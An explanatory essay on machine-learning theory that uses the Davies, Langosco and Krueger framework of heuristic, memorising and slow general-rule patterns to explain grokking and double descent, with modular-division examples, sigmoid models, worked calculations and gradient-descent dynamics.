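# Heuristics, memorisation and slow general rules: three solutions that compete while a neural network trains

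## Three ways to fit the same training set

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to make the network give the right output for each input in a set of examples, and a large network can usually do this in more than one way. It can store the examples one by one, learn a rough regularity that holds for some of them, or learn, often much later, the relation that produced them, in which case it also handles new inputs. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) treats these as three kinds of solution that develop at different speeds inside the same network, and uses them to give a single explanation for two puzzling training curves.

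The usual training method is gradient descent. A computer measures the network's error on the training examples (the loss), changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Researchers keep some examples out of training so that they can measure both training accuracy, the share of training examples the network gets right, and test accuracy, the same share for examples it has not seen.

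An overparameterised network has enough parameters to fit its training set in many different ways, including by storing it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of fitting a high-order polynomial to a handful of points that lie on a straight line. Many settings of the coefficients pass through every point, but a penalty that grows with the order of each term favours the straight line, which fits the points with the smallest penalty. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias because it ranks the solutions without ruling any of them out. Another example, which comes up often in this literature, is weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters that applies throughout training.

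The first of the two puzzling curves is grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Grokking*. The second is double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as the network gets larger or trains for longer. Older statistical theory predicted the first fall and the rise due to overfitting, but not the second fall. Neither curve is common in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that grokking mostly appears on small artificial datasets, and that double descent tends to vanish under the regularisation (such as penalties and early stopping) that practitioners use anyway. They still think such phenomena are useful for stress-testing general theories of how networks learn.

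### One division table, three solutions

Power and colleagues made the task of division modulo 97 famous. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps around, so that 97 counts as 0 and 98 as 1. Dividing *a* by *b* means finding the number which, multiplied by *b*, gives *a* after wrapping. So 5 divided by 2 is 51, because 2 × 51 is 102, which wraps around to 5. With 97 possible dividends and 96 possible divisors (zero is not allowed), there are 97 × 96 = 9,312 pairs. Power and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 400,000 parameters on a random half of the pairs and tested it on the other half. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 5 comes after 4, so it could learn about the numbers only from the training examples.

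The training half leaves 4,656 cells of the table blank. There are 97 to the power of 4,656 ways to fill them in, a number with over 9,000 digits. Every completed table fits the training data perfectly, but only one is the correct table for division.

The quickest regularity to find is that zero divided by anything is zero. This counts as a heuristic here because the network learns it fast and it gives right answers on part of the data, including new pairs whose dividend is zero. Zero is the dividend in 96 of the 9,312 pairs, or one in 97. A network that uses this heuristic and guesses on the other pairs gets those 96 right plus about 95 of the remaining 9,216 by luck, which raises its accuracy from about 1% to about 2%.

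Other true regularities cover just as much of the table. Any number divided by 1 is itself (97 pairs), and any number except zero divided by itself is 1 (96 pairs). Davies and colleagues single out only the zero case, plausibly because the network only has to map one input symbol to one output symbol and can ignore the divisor. Dividing by 1 requires 97 different answers, and dividing a number by itself requires comparing two symbols.

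A memorising solution to the same task is a table of the 4,656 training pairs with their answers. The network has ample room for it. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) count about 6.6 bits for each answer, or roughly 31,000 bits for the whole training half. They also measured that small transformers can hold about 0.785 bits of random information per parameter, so some 39,000 parameters would be enough. The network of Power and colleagues had ten times as many, though its design differed a little from the ones Song and Ye measured.

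Such a table can be right only by luck on a pair it has not stored. *Post-Grokking Collapse* illustrates this with a hand-built memoriser for addition modulo 113.

*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) describes a lookup table that stores 3,830 pairs and outputs only zeros for the rest. If a random draw breaks the tie between these zeros, the table gets one in 113 unseen pairs right, the same as guessing at random.

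The slow rule is modular division itself, which is right on all 9,312 pairs. It is far more compact than the table suggests, because every number from 1 to 96 is a power of a single well-chosen number, modulo 97. Dividing two of them therefore means subtracting one exponent from the other, modulo 96. Power and colleagues note that this division and subtraction are indistinguishable to a network that receives only arbitrary symbols. Zero is not one of these powers, so a network that had learned the subtraction would still need to learn the zero case separately, and the heuristic remains part of the full solution in this task.

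The memorised table and the rule both score 100% on the training half, so training accuracy cannot show which of them a network is using. In the run that Power and colleagues featured most prominently, training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000, but test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. They left weight decay out of that run to show how late the jump in test accuracy can come. On another task, composing permutations of five objects, they found that weight decay more than halved the amount of training data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried. Their networks did not always learn the rule. For one more complicated formula, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, they only memorised the training examples in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the possible equations.

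### An early bump and a fall below chance

Davies and colleagues repeated the division experiment with a similar transformer and examined the long flat stretch before the jump more closely. Test accuracy seems to stay at chance during this stretch on an ordinary plot, but on a logarithmic scale it rises early, falls back, and climbs to the top much later. The early bump is also faintly visible in the curves of Power and colleagues, who noted a double descent in the test loss but not the one in accuracy.

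The early rise comes from the zero heuristic. Davies and colleagues counted the pairs with dividend zero separately and found that the network soon got all of them right, and that the total number of correct test answers peaked at 96. If the test set is half the table, it contains about 48 pairs with dividend zero, and guessing on the other 4,600 or so yields about 48 more correct answers, which matches the peak.

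Then accuracy on the remaining pairs dropped below chance. A network that had learned nothing about them would keep getting one in 97 right, so something was steering it away from the correct answers. Davies and colleagues think the likely cause is the layout of the division table. In the row of pairs with dividend 5, each of the 96 divisors gives a different quotient, so once 51 has appeared as the answer to 5 divided by 2, it is wrong for 5 divided by anything else. The same is true of the columns, since no other number divided by 2 gives 51.

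Suppose that a network partway through memorising has formed loose associations between each symbol and the answers that appear with it in the training set. For 5 divided by 3, a pair outside its training half, it will tend to output training answers from the same row and the same column. These are all wrong, because the correct answer, 34, appears only once in that row and once in that column, at the held-out pair itself. Half the row is in the training set, which rules out 48 of the 96 possible quotients. Guessing from those 48 would never give the right answer, though a random guess from the remaining 48 would be right about 2% of the time, twice as often as chance. A fall below chance therefore suggests that stored answers are affecting the network's output for neighbouring pairs, which would not happen with a clean lookup table.

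The separate count by Davies and colleagues shows where the fall happens but does not isolate its cause, so a second case helps. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained a much simpler network, with a single hidden layer of 256 units, on addition modulo 97, using 30% of the pairs. Sums have the same layout as quotients, each appearing once per row and once per column. When training accuracy first reached 99%, test accuracy was below 0.01%. With about 6,600 test pairs, this means the network got every answer wrong, whereas blind guessing would have got about 68 right. Swaroop does not discuss this result, and it comes from one preprint on one small design, but it is too low to be due to chance, and the table's layout can explain it.

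When a grokking curve shows test accuracy near chance, the network may have learned one thing correctly and be systematically wrong about everything else. On division, for example, a network that gets every pair with a zero dividend right and every other test pair wrong has a test accuracy of 1 in 97, the same as guessing.

It may also describe a network that has made substantial progress towards learning the rule. Swaroop took the same early snapshot, kept only the dominant wave in each unit's weights, and rebuilt the network from these cleaned-up waves. The rebuilt network answered 81% of the test pairs correctly, while the original had answered none correctly. Memorising and rule-building evidently overlap in time, and the order "heuristic, memory, rule" describes when each comes to dominate the answers.

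### Where the classification comes from

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2022) first presented their framework at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and posted a fuller paper under the same title in March 2023. They objected that researchers had studied grokking and double descent separately although the curves look alike. Several groups had already explained double descent as the result of a network learning different features at different speeds, and Davies and colleagues extended that idea to grokking.

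A pattern, in their terms, is any one mechanism by which a network classifies some of its inputs. They describe each pattern by four properties: its speed; its coverage, which is the largest share of the training examples it can ever get right; how well it does on new inputs; and its preference. When several patterns fit the same training examples, the preferred one decides what the network answers on new inputs. For the division task, the patterns have the following properties.

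| | Speed | Coverage of the training pairs | New inputs | Preferred in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic (zero divided by anything is zero) | Fastest | About 1% | Right wherever it applies | No |
| Memorising solution (table of training pairs) | Fast, but after the heuristic | All | At or below chance | No |
| Slow rule (modular division) | Slow | All | Right | Yes |

The same sequence of heuristic, memorisation and slow pattern can also produce double descent, depending on how much of the data the heuristic and the slow pattern each cover. In division, the heuristic covers so little that its early success is barely visible, and the rule covers everything, so the curve looks like one late jump. If the heuristic covers much more of the data and the slow pattern doesn't cover all of it, the curve shows a clear early improvement, a setback while memorising takes over, and a partial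 recovery. Davies and colleagues show with a small set of equations that changing the coverage of these two patterns is enough to turn one curve into the other.

They also had a practical motive. It is hard to predict how a network will behave on inputs unlike its training data, and they argue that developers may need to be sure a system is safe before they scale it up to a level they could no longer control. A theory of which solutions a network learns, and when, might help with that. They concede that the same theory could speed up the development of dangerous capabilities, and they call their argument for going ahead anyway speculative.

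The speeds of the three solutions in the table can vary between networks. Song and Ye, who build on this framework, trained transformers of many sizes on modular division. Some of the smaller ones learned the general rule without delay, even though by Song and Ye's estimate they had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set.

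## A mathematical model of three patterns learned at different speeds

Davies and colleagues turn one training curve into the other using equations that involve no neural network. In their model, training is the growth of a few patterns, each of which correctly predicts a rising share of the training examples. The model calculates training and test accuracy from those shares.

### The equations

For each pattern, let p(t) be the probability that it gets a training example right at time t:

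p(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−α(t − b)))

This is an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) with three settings. The coverage γ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The inflection point b is the time when the pattern reaches half its ceiling. The learning speed α sets the steepness, and the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/α units of time. Despite α's name, when a pattern arrives depends mostly on b. A pattern with a large α and a late b arrives late and suddenly, like the rule in grokking.

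The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. The model assumes that the patterns succeed or fail independently of one another, so the chance that all three fail is the product of their separate chances of failing:

training accuracy = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Test accuracy needs one more number for each pattern, a generalisation value g between 0 (always wrong on new inputs) and 1 (always right). For every possible set A of patterns, P(A) is the probability that exactly those patterns fit a training example, and G(A) is the average of their generalisation values. Then:

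test accuracy = the sum, over all sets A, of P(A) × G(A)

An appendix to the paper gives an intuition for the averaging. Each pattern has a domain, which is the set of inputs it can handle. If a new input falls into several domains, one of those patterns handles it at random, unless the preferred pattern is among them. The preferred pattern handles every new input in its domain, so G(A) equals that pattern's g whenever A includes it.

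### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. It assumes that the heuristic and the rule are always right on new inputs (g = 1), the memorising solution is always wrong on them (g = 0), and the rule is the preferred pattern. The heuristic can cover 0.7 of the training examples, the memorising solution all of them, and the rule 0.8. With α = 1 throughout and inflection points at times 10, 30 and 60 respectively, the heuristic is practically complete by time 20, the memorising solution by time 45, and the rule by time 80.

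At time 20 only the heuristic is working. Training accuracy is 0.7, and so is test accuracy (0.7 × 1).

At time 45 the memorising solution fits every training example, so training accuracy is 1. The heuristic also fits 0.7 of the examples. On these, the average of the heuristic's score of 1 and the memorising solution's score of 0 is 0.5, which contributes 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to test accuracy. The other 0.3 have only the memorising solution and contribute nothing. Test accuracy has halved to 0.35, although the heuristic is as good as before.

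At time 80 the rule has joined them, and four sets of patterns have a probability above zero.

| Patterns that fit the example | Share of training examples | G, rule preferred | Contribution | G, no preference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic, memory and rule | 0.7 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 | 2/3 | 0.37 |
| Memory and rule | 0.3 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 | 1/2 | 0.12 |
| Heuristic and memory | 0.7 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 1/2 | 0.07 | 1/2 | 0.07 |
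| Memory only | 0.3 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Test accuracy** | | | **0.87** | | **0.56** |

Test accuracy therefore goes from 0.70 to 0.35 to 0.87. Test error falls from its untrained level to 0.30, rises to 0.65, then falls to 0.13, which is double descent.

The model produces grokking when only two coverages are changed. The heuristic now covers 0.01 of the examples, roughly the share of division pairs with a zero dividend, and the rule covers all of them. At time 20, training and test accuracy are both 0.01. At time 45, training accuracy is 1 and test accuracy is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. At time 80, the rule fits every example and overrides the other patterns, so test accuracy is 1. On an ordinary plot, test accuracy looks like a flat line followed by a jump. If the rule did not override the other patterns, test accuracy at time 80 would be 0.01 × 2/3 + 0.99 × 1/2, or about 0.50.

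With these generalisation values the whole sum shrinks to a short formula. If h, m and r are the current probabilities for heuristic, memory and rule, and the rule is the preferred pattern, then:

test accuracy = r + (1 − r) × h × (1 − m/2)

So before the rule appears, memorising can undo at most half of the heuristic's gain. By the same formula, the second peak is higher than the first if the rule covers more than h/(2 − h) of the examples, where h is now the heuristic's full coverage. For a heuristic that covers 0.7, the threshold is about 0.54. A rule that covers less than the threshold brings only a partial recovery.

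### The two claims

The paper's first claim is that grokking and epoch-wise double descent (double descent over training time) share their dynamics. Both happen when a network first learns fast patterns that generalise poorly, but training ultimately favours a slower pattern that generalises well. Power and colleagues had distinguished the two because in grokking the improvement comes long after the network has fitted its training set. In the model, the slow rule's inflection point determines the length of that delay. Moving it from 60 to 60,000 only lengthens the flat part of the curve.

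Davies and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in support. In the first, on double descent, the later layers of a network learned faster than the earlier ones, and adjusting the training step size for each layer removed the hump in test error. In the second, on grokking, a simple network generalised sooner when its embedding, the part that turns symbols into numbers, had a higher learning rate than the part that produced the answer. In both cases the test curve depended on the relative speed of early and late layers, as expected if double descent and grokking share the same dynamics.

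Weight decay fits the claim less well. Studies of double descent found that it limits a network's capacity and can prevent the network from learning slow features. In grokking, however, weight decay makes the network learn the slow rule earlier. Davies and colleagues acknowledge the difference and speculate that in grokking weight decay mainly hinders memorising. That may be right, but the equations have no term for weight decay, so they cannot explain why it would hinder learning the slow pattern in double descent and help in grokking.

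In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test by splitting each network into an encoder, which turns an input into an internal representation, and a readout, the final layer that turns the representation into an answer. They measured the encoder's quality by randomly discarding dimensions of the representation and checking how well the classes stayed separable. On modular addition, permutation composition and a third artificial task, the encoder improved steadily. The share of this improvement that came before test accuracy began to climb was 20–80% when measured on training inputs and 5–50% when measured on test inputs. Meanwhile, the readout was adapting mostly to the training examples.

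They then looked at a case of epoch-wise double descent that they had produced with label noise (deliberately wrong labels in the training set). The encoder got worse while test accuracy fell, and the wrong labels came to dominate the updates to the readout during the recovery. Patterns in the model of Davies and colleagues can only grow, so test accuracy in that model falls only when a poorly generalising pattern gains ground, whereas the label-noise case seems to involve real decay.

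However, the evidence does not cleanly separate grokking from double descent, because Chou and colleagues found similar decay in a well-known example of grokking on images of handwritten digits. The experimenters in that example had multiplied the initial weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Chou and colleagues also attribute both phenomena to two processes running at different speeds. Their results support the broad idea of unequal speeds, but make it doubtful that similar accuracy curves imply similar events inside the network.

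The second claim is that model size acts like training time. If t stands for the number of parameters, then among networks trained for the same time, small ones should show the heuristic, intermediate ones memorisation and large ones the rule. Davies and colleagues found grokking as a function of size when they varied the width of transformers trained on division. However, the small networks of Song and Ye that learned the rule without delay do not follow this order.

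Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, offer a rival account in which a network can be too narrow to generalise from its training examples, however long it trains. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. A network of width 32 with 2,600 training examples memorised them and did not generalise, while a network of width 64 with 3,000 examples grokked. In their account, the narrower network keeps memorising because, with so few examples, memorising takes smaller parameters than the rule needs to produce an equally strong output. More training would not change that comparison, but a wider network would, because wider networks needed fewer examples before the rule took smaller parameters than memorising.

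They also found that a network of width 8, too small to store 3,000 examples, sometimes learned part of the rule because it had no other way to reduce its training error. Its parameters grew in magnitude as it did so, whereas in grokking they tend to shrink. Two networks can therefore show a late rise in test accuracy for different reasons. The second claim holds as a loose analogy between two sets of curves, but Huang and colleagues give good reasons not to treat adding parameters as equivalent to training for more steps.

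### Do the patterns develop independently?

The product in the training formula is correct only if the examples one pattern gets right are unrelated to those another gets right. This is unlikely, since some examples are easier than others, but assuming independence does little harm. In the double-descent example, the final test accuracy is 0.87 with independence, 0.80 if the rule covers every example that the heuristic covers, and 0.90 if the two overlap as little as their coverages allow. The curve has the same shape in all three cases.

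A more serious problem is that the model assumes each pattern follows its own sigmoid, independently of the others. Gradient descent changes the parameters in response to error, so once the network uses one pattern to classify an example correctly and confidently, that example contributes very little to learning any other pattern. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with a small network that has to separate two groups of points in a plane. When the experimenters shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not help. The paper also proves, for a simplified model of very wide networks with two coupled features, that strengthening the dominant feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker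 one.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, work out the size of this effect for a memorising solution and a general one. Their transformer receives 100 labelled items and then one of the same items without its label. It can store the label of every item in its parameters, or it can learn to find the matching item in the list and copy its label, which also works for items that were not in its training data. In their simplified version, one circuit stores the labels, another copies them from the list, and the network adds the two outputs. The circuits share no parameters, so this is close to the most favourable case for independence.

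Even so, the copying circuit develops at a speed proportional to c/N, where N is the number of items in the list and c is the average probability that the memorising circuit still assigns to the wrong label. At the start, c is about 0.5. If the memorising circuit reaches 99% confidence, c falls to 0.01 and the copying circuit develops about fifty times more slowly. If memorisation is complete before the copying circuit forms, the copying circuit never forms. At first, the copying circuit does not slow memorisation in return, because it is too undeveloped to explain much of the data.

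*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar competition between two circuits, in which the network shifts weight towards whichever predicts more reliably. A circuit that forms early therefore gains an advantage over one that is still forming.

In grokking, once the memorising solution fits every training example, little error is left to drive the learning of the rule. The model's independent sigmoids leave out this effect, so the rule's curve rises as it would without memorisation. A weak remaining signal could explain the very long delay in the run that Power and colleagues featured, though that run alone cannot confirm it. One could repair the model by making the rule's speed depend on how much error the memorising solution leaves. The three separate curves would then become coupled equations like those of Nguyen and Reddy.

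The speeds are also harder to measure separately than they appear in the model. Song and Ye timed memorisation on random labels, where there is no rule to find, but they had to time generalisation on real division, where a network may also be memorising. They leave the interference between the two processes to future work.

### What the model assumes without explaining

In the equations, whether the network gets a point right depends on whether that point is in the training set or the test set. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that this makes no sense for a real network when both sets come from the same source, because the network's answer depends only on the input and the parameters. They include the distinction to represent overfitting, and suggest reading g as the share of correct answers among all the inputs that a pattern handles, whether or not they occurred in training. This reading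 works for counting correct answers, but g is fixed, so the model cannot represent a pattern that starts out crude and becomes more accurate on new inputs.

The model also has no guessing. The paper does not define G for examples that no pattern fits, and the natural choice is to count those answers as wrong. As a result, the equations reproduce the shape of the small dip in the division experiment but not its cause. In the worked example, test accuracy fell from 0.01 to 0.005 because memorising spoiled half of the answers that the heuristic had got right. In the actual experiment, the fall came from the pairs that the heuristic does not cover.

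If we add guessing to the model wherever no pattern applies, and the heuristic keeps all of its own pairs, test accuracy falls from about 2.1% before memorisation to about 1.0% after it. The whole fall comes from the other pairs, as it did in the experiment.

The preference for the rule is also assumed, not derived from the model. In the worked example, it raises the final test accuracy from 0.56 to 0.87 in one case and from 0.50 to 1.0 in the other. Without it, a network that had fully learned the rule would still get half of the test examples wrong, which is not what happens in grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that the preference arises because the rule produces equally strong outputs from smaller parameters.

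The model also doesn't explain why memorisation should come between the heuristic and the rule. Memorisation's inflection point is in the middle because the authors put it there. One suggestion is that individual examples are all about equally hard to store, so a network memorises most of them within a fairly short stretch of training. Regularities vary much more in how hard they are to learn. A network finds some before it has memorised much and others long afterwards, so in between it would mostly be memorising. On this view, early improvement would require easy regularities and late improvement would require hard ones.

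Song and Ye provide some support for the first half of this idea. Across their datasets, the time needed to memorise random labels depended almost entirely on how much of the network's capacity the labels took up. Their fitted curve puts that time at about 15 passes through the data when the labels used the least capacity and about 3,600 when they used the most. Memorisation may therefore have a characteristic speed for a given network and dataset, but its place in the order in which the three patterns are learned isn't fixed.

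### What the equations can establish

The model has twelve adjustable numbers, four for each of the three patterns, plus the choice of a preferred pattern. With that much freedom, reproducing two curves whose shapes were already known is not very impressive.

The model shows that a sudden jump in test accuracy does not require a sudden change in how the network learns, since an ordinary S-curve that starts late looks the same. Test accuracy can also fall without the network losing anything it had learned, because in the model every pattern is still growing or complete at the bottom of the dip.

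The model also makes testable predictions. Test accuracy should rise early wherever a fast heuristic covers even a small part of the data, as it did on division. If the slow pattern causes the second improvement, speeding it up or removing it should change the curve. Davies and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing or accelerating the slow features eliminated double descent.

A harder test would be to measure the speeds first and then predict a curve that nobody has seen. Song and Ye tried something close to this for a single quantity, the model size at which grokking begins. They timed memorisation and generalisation separately and used those measurements to predict this size for ten division tasks. The predictions put the tasks in almost exactly the right order, but the predicted sizes were typically about 48% too large.

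## Why heuristics are learned first

Davies and colleagues gave the heuristic the earliest inflection point in their equations, so it comes first. Gradient descent provides a reason for that order, even in a linear model, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results.

### A separate speed for each direction in the data

Write x for the input, w for the weights and w · x for the output. Let the loss be half the squared error, averaged over the training examples, and let training move the weights continuously downhill. If some setting w* fits every example, the weights obey

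dw/dt = −C (w − w*)

where C is the average of the matrix xxᵀ over the training examples. C has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it simply multiplies by a number λ, the eigenvalue. Along such a direction the remaining error e shrinks in proportion to its own size (de/dt = −λe), so

e(t) = e(0) × exp(−λt)

The error falls to 1% of its initial value when λt reaches 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. That takes 4.6 units of time if λ = 1 and 460 if λ = 0.01.

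The eigenvalue λ is the average squared size of the inputs along that direction. If a feature equals a in a fraction q of the examples and 0 in the rest, its λ is about qa². Other things being equal, the model therefore learns common features before rare ones. But a larger value can make up for rarity, since a feature with ten times the value needs only a hundredth of the frequency to have the same λ.

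In an invented training set of 1,000 examples, one shared input is 1 for half of the examples and 0 for the rest. Whenever it is 1, the right answer is +1. Each example also has its own input, which is 1 for that example and 0 for all the others, so the model can store any answer in a single weight. The heuristic "if the shared input is 1, answer +1" has a λ of about 0.5, and the model learns 99% of it in about 9 units of time. Storing the answer to a single example has a λ of 0.001 and takes about 4,600 units. The heuristic is learned 500 times faster because 500 examples change the shared input's weight in the same direction at every step, while only one example changes the weight on its own input. By the same reasoning, a linear model would learn the zero-dividend heuristic, which applies to about 48 of the division task's training pairs, roughly 48 times as fast as any single pair.

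Suppose that 50 of the 500 examples are exceptions, with −1 as the right answer. By time 10 the model outputs about 0.8 for all 500, which has the wrong sign for the exceptions. Their private weights then slowly correct this, and the output for the exceptions crosses zero at about time 590. Memorising the exceptions removes the training errors but doesn't change the heuristic, so the output for a new example with the shared input on, which has no private weight, stays at 0.8.

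### From linear models to networks

A very wide neural network behaves almost as if it were linear in its parameters. Its training then depends on a fixed table of similarities between examples, the neural tangent kernel, and the error along each eigenvector of that table shrinks exponentially, faster for larger eigenvalues. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) apply this to data that fall into clusters of unequal size. They prove for linear networks that directions pointing to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. They also trained a small nonlinear network on photographs of birds, in which 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the land birds in front of land. The components with large eigenvalues depended mainly on the background, not the bird.

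What a network learns first depends on its architecture as well as its data. According to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), the kernel strongly favours simple functions in commonly used architectures. Simplicity bias is the general tendency to learn simple functions before complex ones.

A second layer of weights changes the shape of the learning curve. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, use a formula from earlier work on two-layer linear networks, in which the strength of each direction grows as

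a(t) = γ / (1 + (γ/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st))

Here γ is the final strength, a₀ is the tiny starting strength, and s measures how closely the inputs along that direction vary with the right answers. The speed of learning depends only on the inputs in a single layer, but with two layers it depends on how well the inputs predict the answer, so a feature that predicts nothing is not learned sooner just because it is common.

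This is the S-curve that Davies and colleagues assumed, with α = 2s and b = ln(γ/a₀ − 1)/(2s). If γ is 1 and a₀ is one millionth, a direction with s = 1 reaches half its final strength at time 6.9 and takes 2.2 units of time to climb from 10% to 90%. A direction with s = 0.01 reaches half strength at about 690 and takes about 220 units to make the same climb. Stronger directions are therefore learned both earlier and faster, whereas Davies and colleagues set timing and speed independently. The two curves look equally steep on the logarithmic time axis often used in grokking plots, so the difference in speed is easy to miss there.

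When the initial weights are small, the loss of a two-layer network often falls in steps, with a plateau before the network learns each new feature. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) predict the order and timing of these steps, including for some nonlinear networks. For modular addition, they predict that the network learns the waves that make up the solution from largest to smallest. The theory is incomplete for deeper networks. Establishing that they learn in steps throughout training is an open problem, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025).

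### What networks learn in their first steps

Many networks contain bias terms, which are adjustable constants that act like an input that is always 1, a feature every example shares. By the linear argument, such a network should first learn the best answer that ignores the input, known as the optimal constant solution. For squared error, this is the average of the training answers.

Rubruck and colleagues looked for this stage in a task where each of eight items has several correct labels and some labels apply to many items. At first, linear networks and convolutional networks (a standard design for images) gave nearly the same output for every item, close to the average answer. Human volunteers, who spent three days learning which plants belonged to which planets, also overused the most common labels at the start.

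Removing the bias terms eliminated this stage in the linear networks but not in the convolutional ones. The convolutional networks skipped it only when the experimenters also put each class of image in its own part of a larger picture, so that the classes had nothing in common. This is good evidence that shared input causes the effect, although the comparison with people is only qualitative. In the division table every answer appears equally often, so a network that had learned only the answer frequencies would do no better than chance.

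Researchers have studied the next stage for longer. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) compared networks with linear classifiers during training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD is the usual version of gradient descent, and it estimates the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step. They measured how much information the network's answers carry about the correct label, and how much of that information the linear classifier's answers already provide.

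One of their tasks was to separate five classes of small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset from the other five. When the network had just become as accurate as the linear classifier, 80% of the information in its answers was redundant in this sense. For an artificial classifier with the same accuracy but random mistakes, the figure was 31%. Several linear classifiers do equally well on this task, and Nakkiran and colleagues chose the one that best matched the network at that moment, which tends to raise the figure. However, they saw the same pattern on three other tasks, where they used the best linear classifier.

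They then compared an 18-layer network with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. Each shallower network explained the deep network's performance up to some point in training. The deeper of these did so for longer, but the stages became less distinct. The figure for the six-layer network was 72%, against 40% for its random counterpart. The deep network also kept what it had learned in the simpler stages after fitting all its training examples, much as the network trained on the invented dataset kept its heuristic after storing the exceptions.

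Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, changed the training data but not the network. They made copies of CIFAR-10 that preserved only some of its statistics. The crudest copy had the correct average image for each class and the correct covariances (how pairs of pixels vary together), but was otherwise random. Image generators produced two more copies, each more realistic than the last.

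Refinetti and colleagues trained the same 18-layer network on each copy and tested it on real photographs. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the crudest copy was as accurate as one trained on the originals, which seems to have used only the averages and covariances of the photographs during that time. Networks trained on the more realistic copies matched its accuracy for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The same order appeared in several other designs, including a vision transformer. It also appeared in a network that had already learned to classify a much larger collection of images, so random initial weights cannot be the only cause.

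Studies of language models provide similar evidence. *Position* (2026), an argument for studying how models change during training, cites work in which early predictions follow the frequencies of single words, and other work that finds a circuit for pairs of adjacent words early in training.

### Simple, frequent or strong?

*Position* also raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that are unusually frequent in the training data, rather than simplicity itself, and that the most frequent patterns in nature may happen to be simple. The linear argument fits this explanation, because its eigenvalues depend on how common and how strong a feature is, with no separate term for simplicity.

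Researchers mean different things by "simple". *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several conflicting definitions, including ones based on frequency, sensitivity and geometry. The smallest model of Refinetti and colleagues, a single artificial neuron that separated two classes with a straight line, illustrates the problem. As the line turned, the neuron used averages, then covariances, then finer statistics, but the line was no more complex at the end than at the beginning.

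Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, used handwritten digits to separate the effect of a clue's simplicity from that of its strength. They added a single bright pixel to each training image, in a position that gave away the digit. Although this clue is very simple, a network trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for a long time before it began to use the pixel at its original brightness. When the pixel was brighter, networks trained with SGD used it more readily.

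The experiment compared SGD with Muon, an optimiser (a rule for turning the slope of the loss into parameter changes) that makes the changes equal in size across directions. With Muon, the network used both clues from early in training. On images without the pixel, it did worse than the network trained with SGD if the pixel had been faint in training, and better if the pixel had been bright.

The theory explains the difference. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent takes time proportional to 1/s to learn a direction of strength s, so a direction 100 times weaker takes 100 times as long. A simplified version of Muon takes time proportional to √s, so it learns the weaker direction in a tenth of the time it needs for the stronger one. The early lead of strong, common features therefore comes from gradient descent and similar methods, and a different optimiser can remove it. This matters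 in practice because developers already use Muon to train large language models.

Learning shared features first can also favour a general solution over a heuristic. In another experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, a linear network had to map four numbers to four fixed outputs. The numbers came from seven sources, each with its own code for them, and the outputs went to seven channels. The network trained on 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel. With SGD it learned the common mapping and got the other combinations right, while with simplified Muon it memorised the 14 separately. The general solution here was also what the examples had in common, and gradient descent found it without a long delay. So if a rule takes much longer to learn than a heuristic, as in division, the reason cannot simply be that few examples support it.

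### When a heuristic stays

A heuristic that already fits the training examples leaves little error to drive further learning, so a network that learns the heuristic first may not go on to learn the better solution.

Suppose, in another invented example, that two input features each predict every answer perfectly. The heuristic uses a feature of size 3, and the rule uses one of size 1. A linear model that starts with zero weights ends with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, so the heuristic contributes 0.9 of each correct output and the rule contributes 0.1. The loss is then zero, so more training doesn't change the weights. On a new example where the two disagree, the model follows the heuristic because its contribution is larger.

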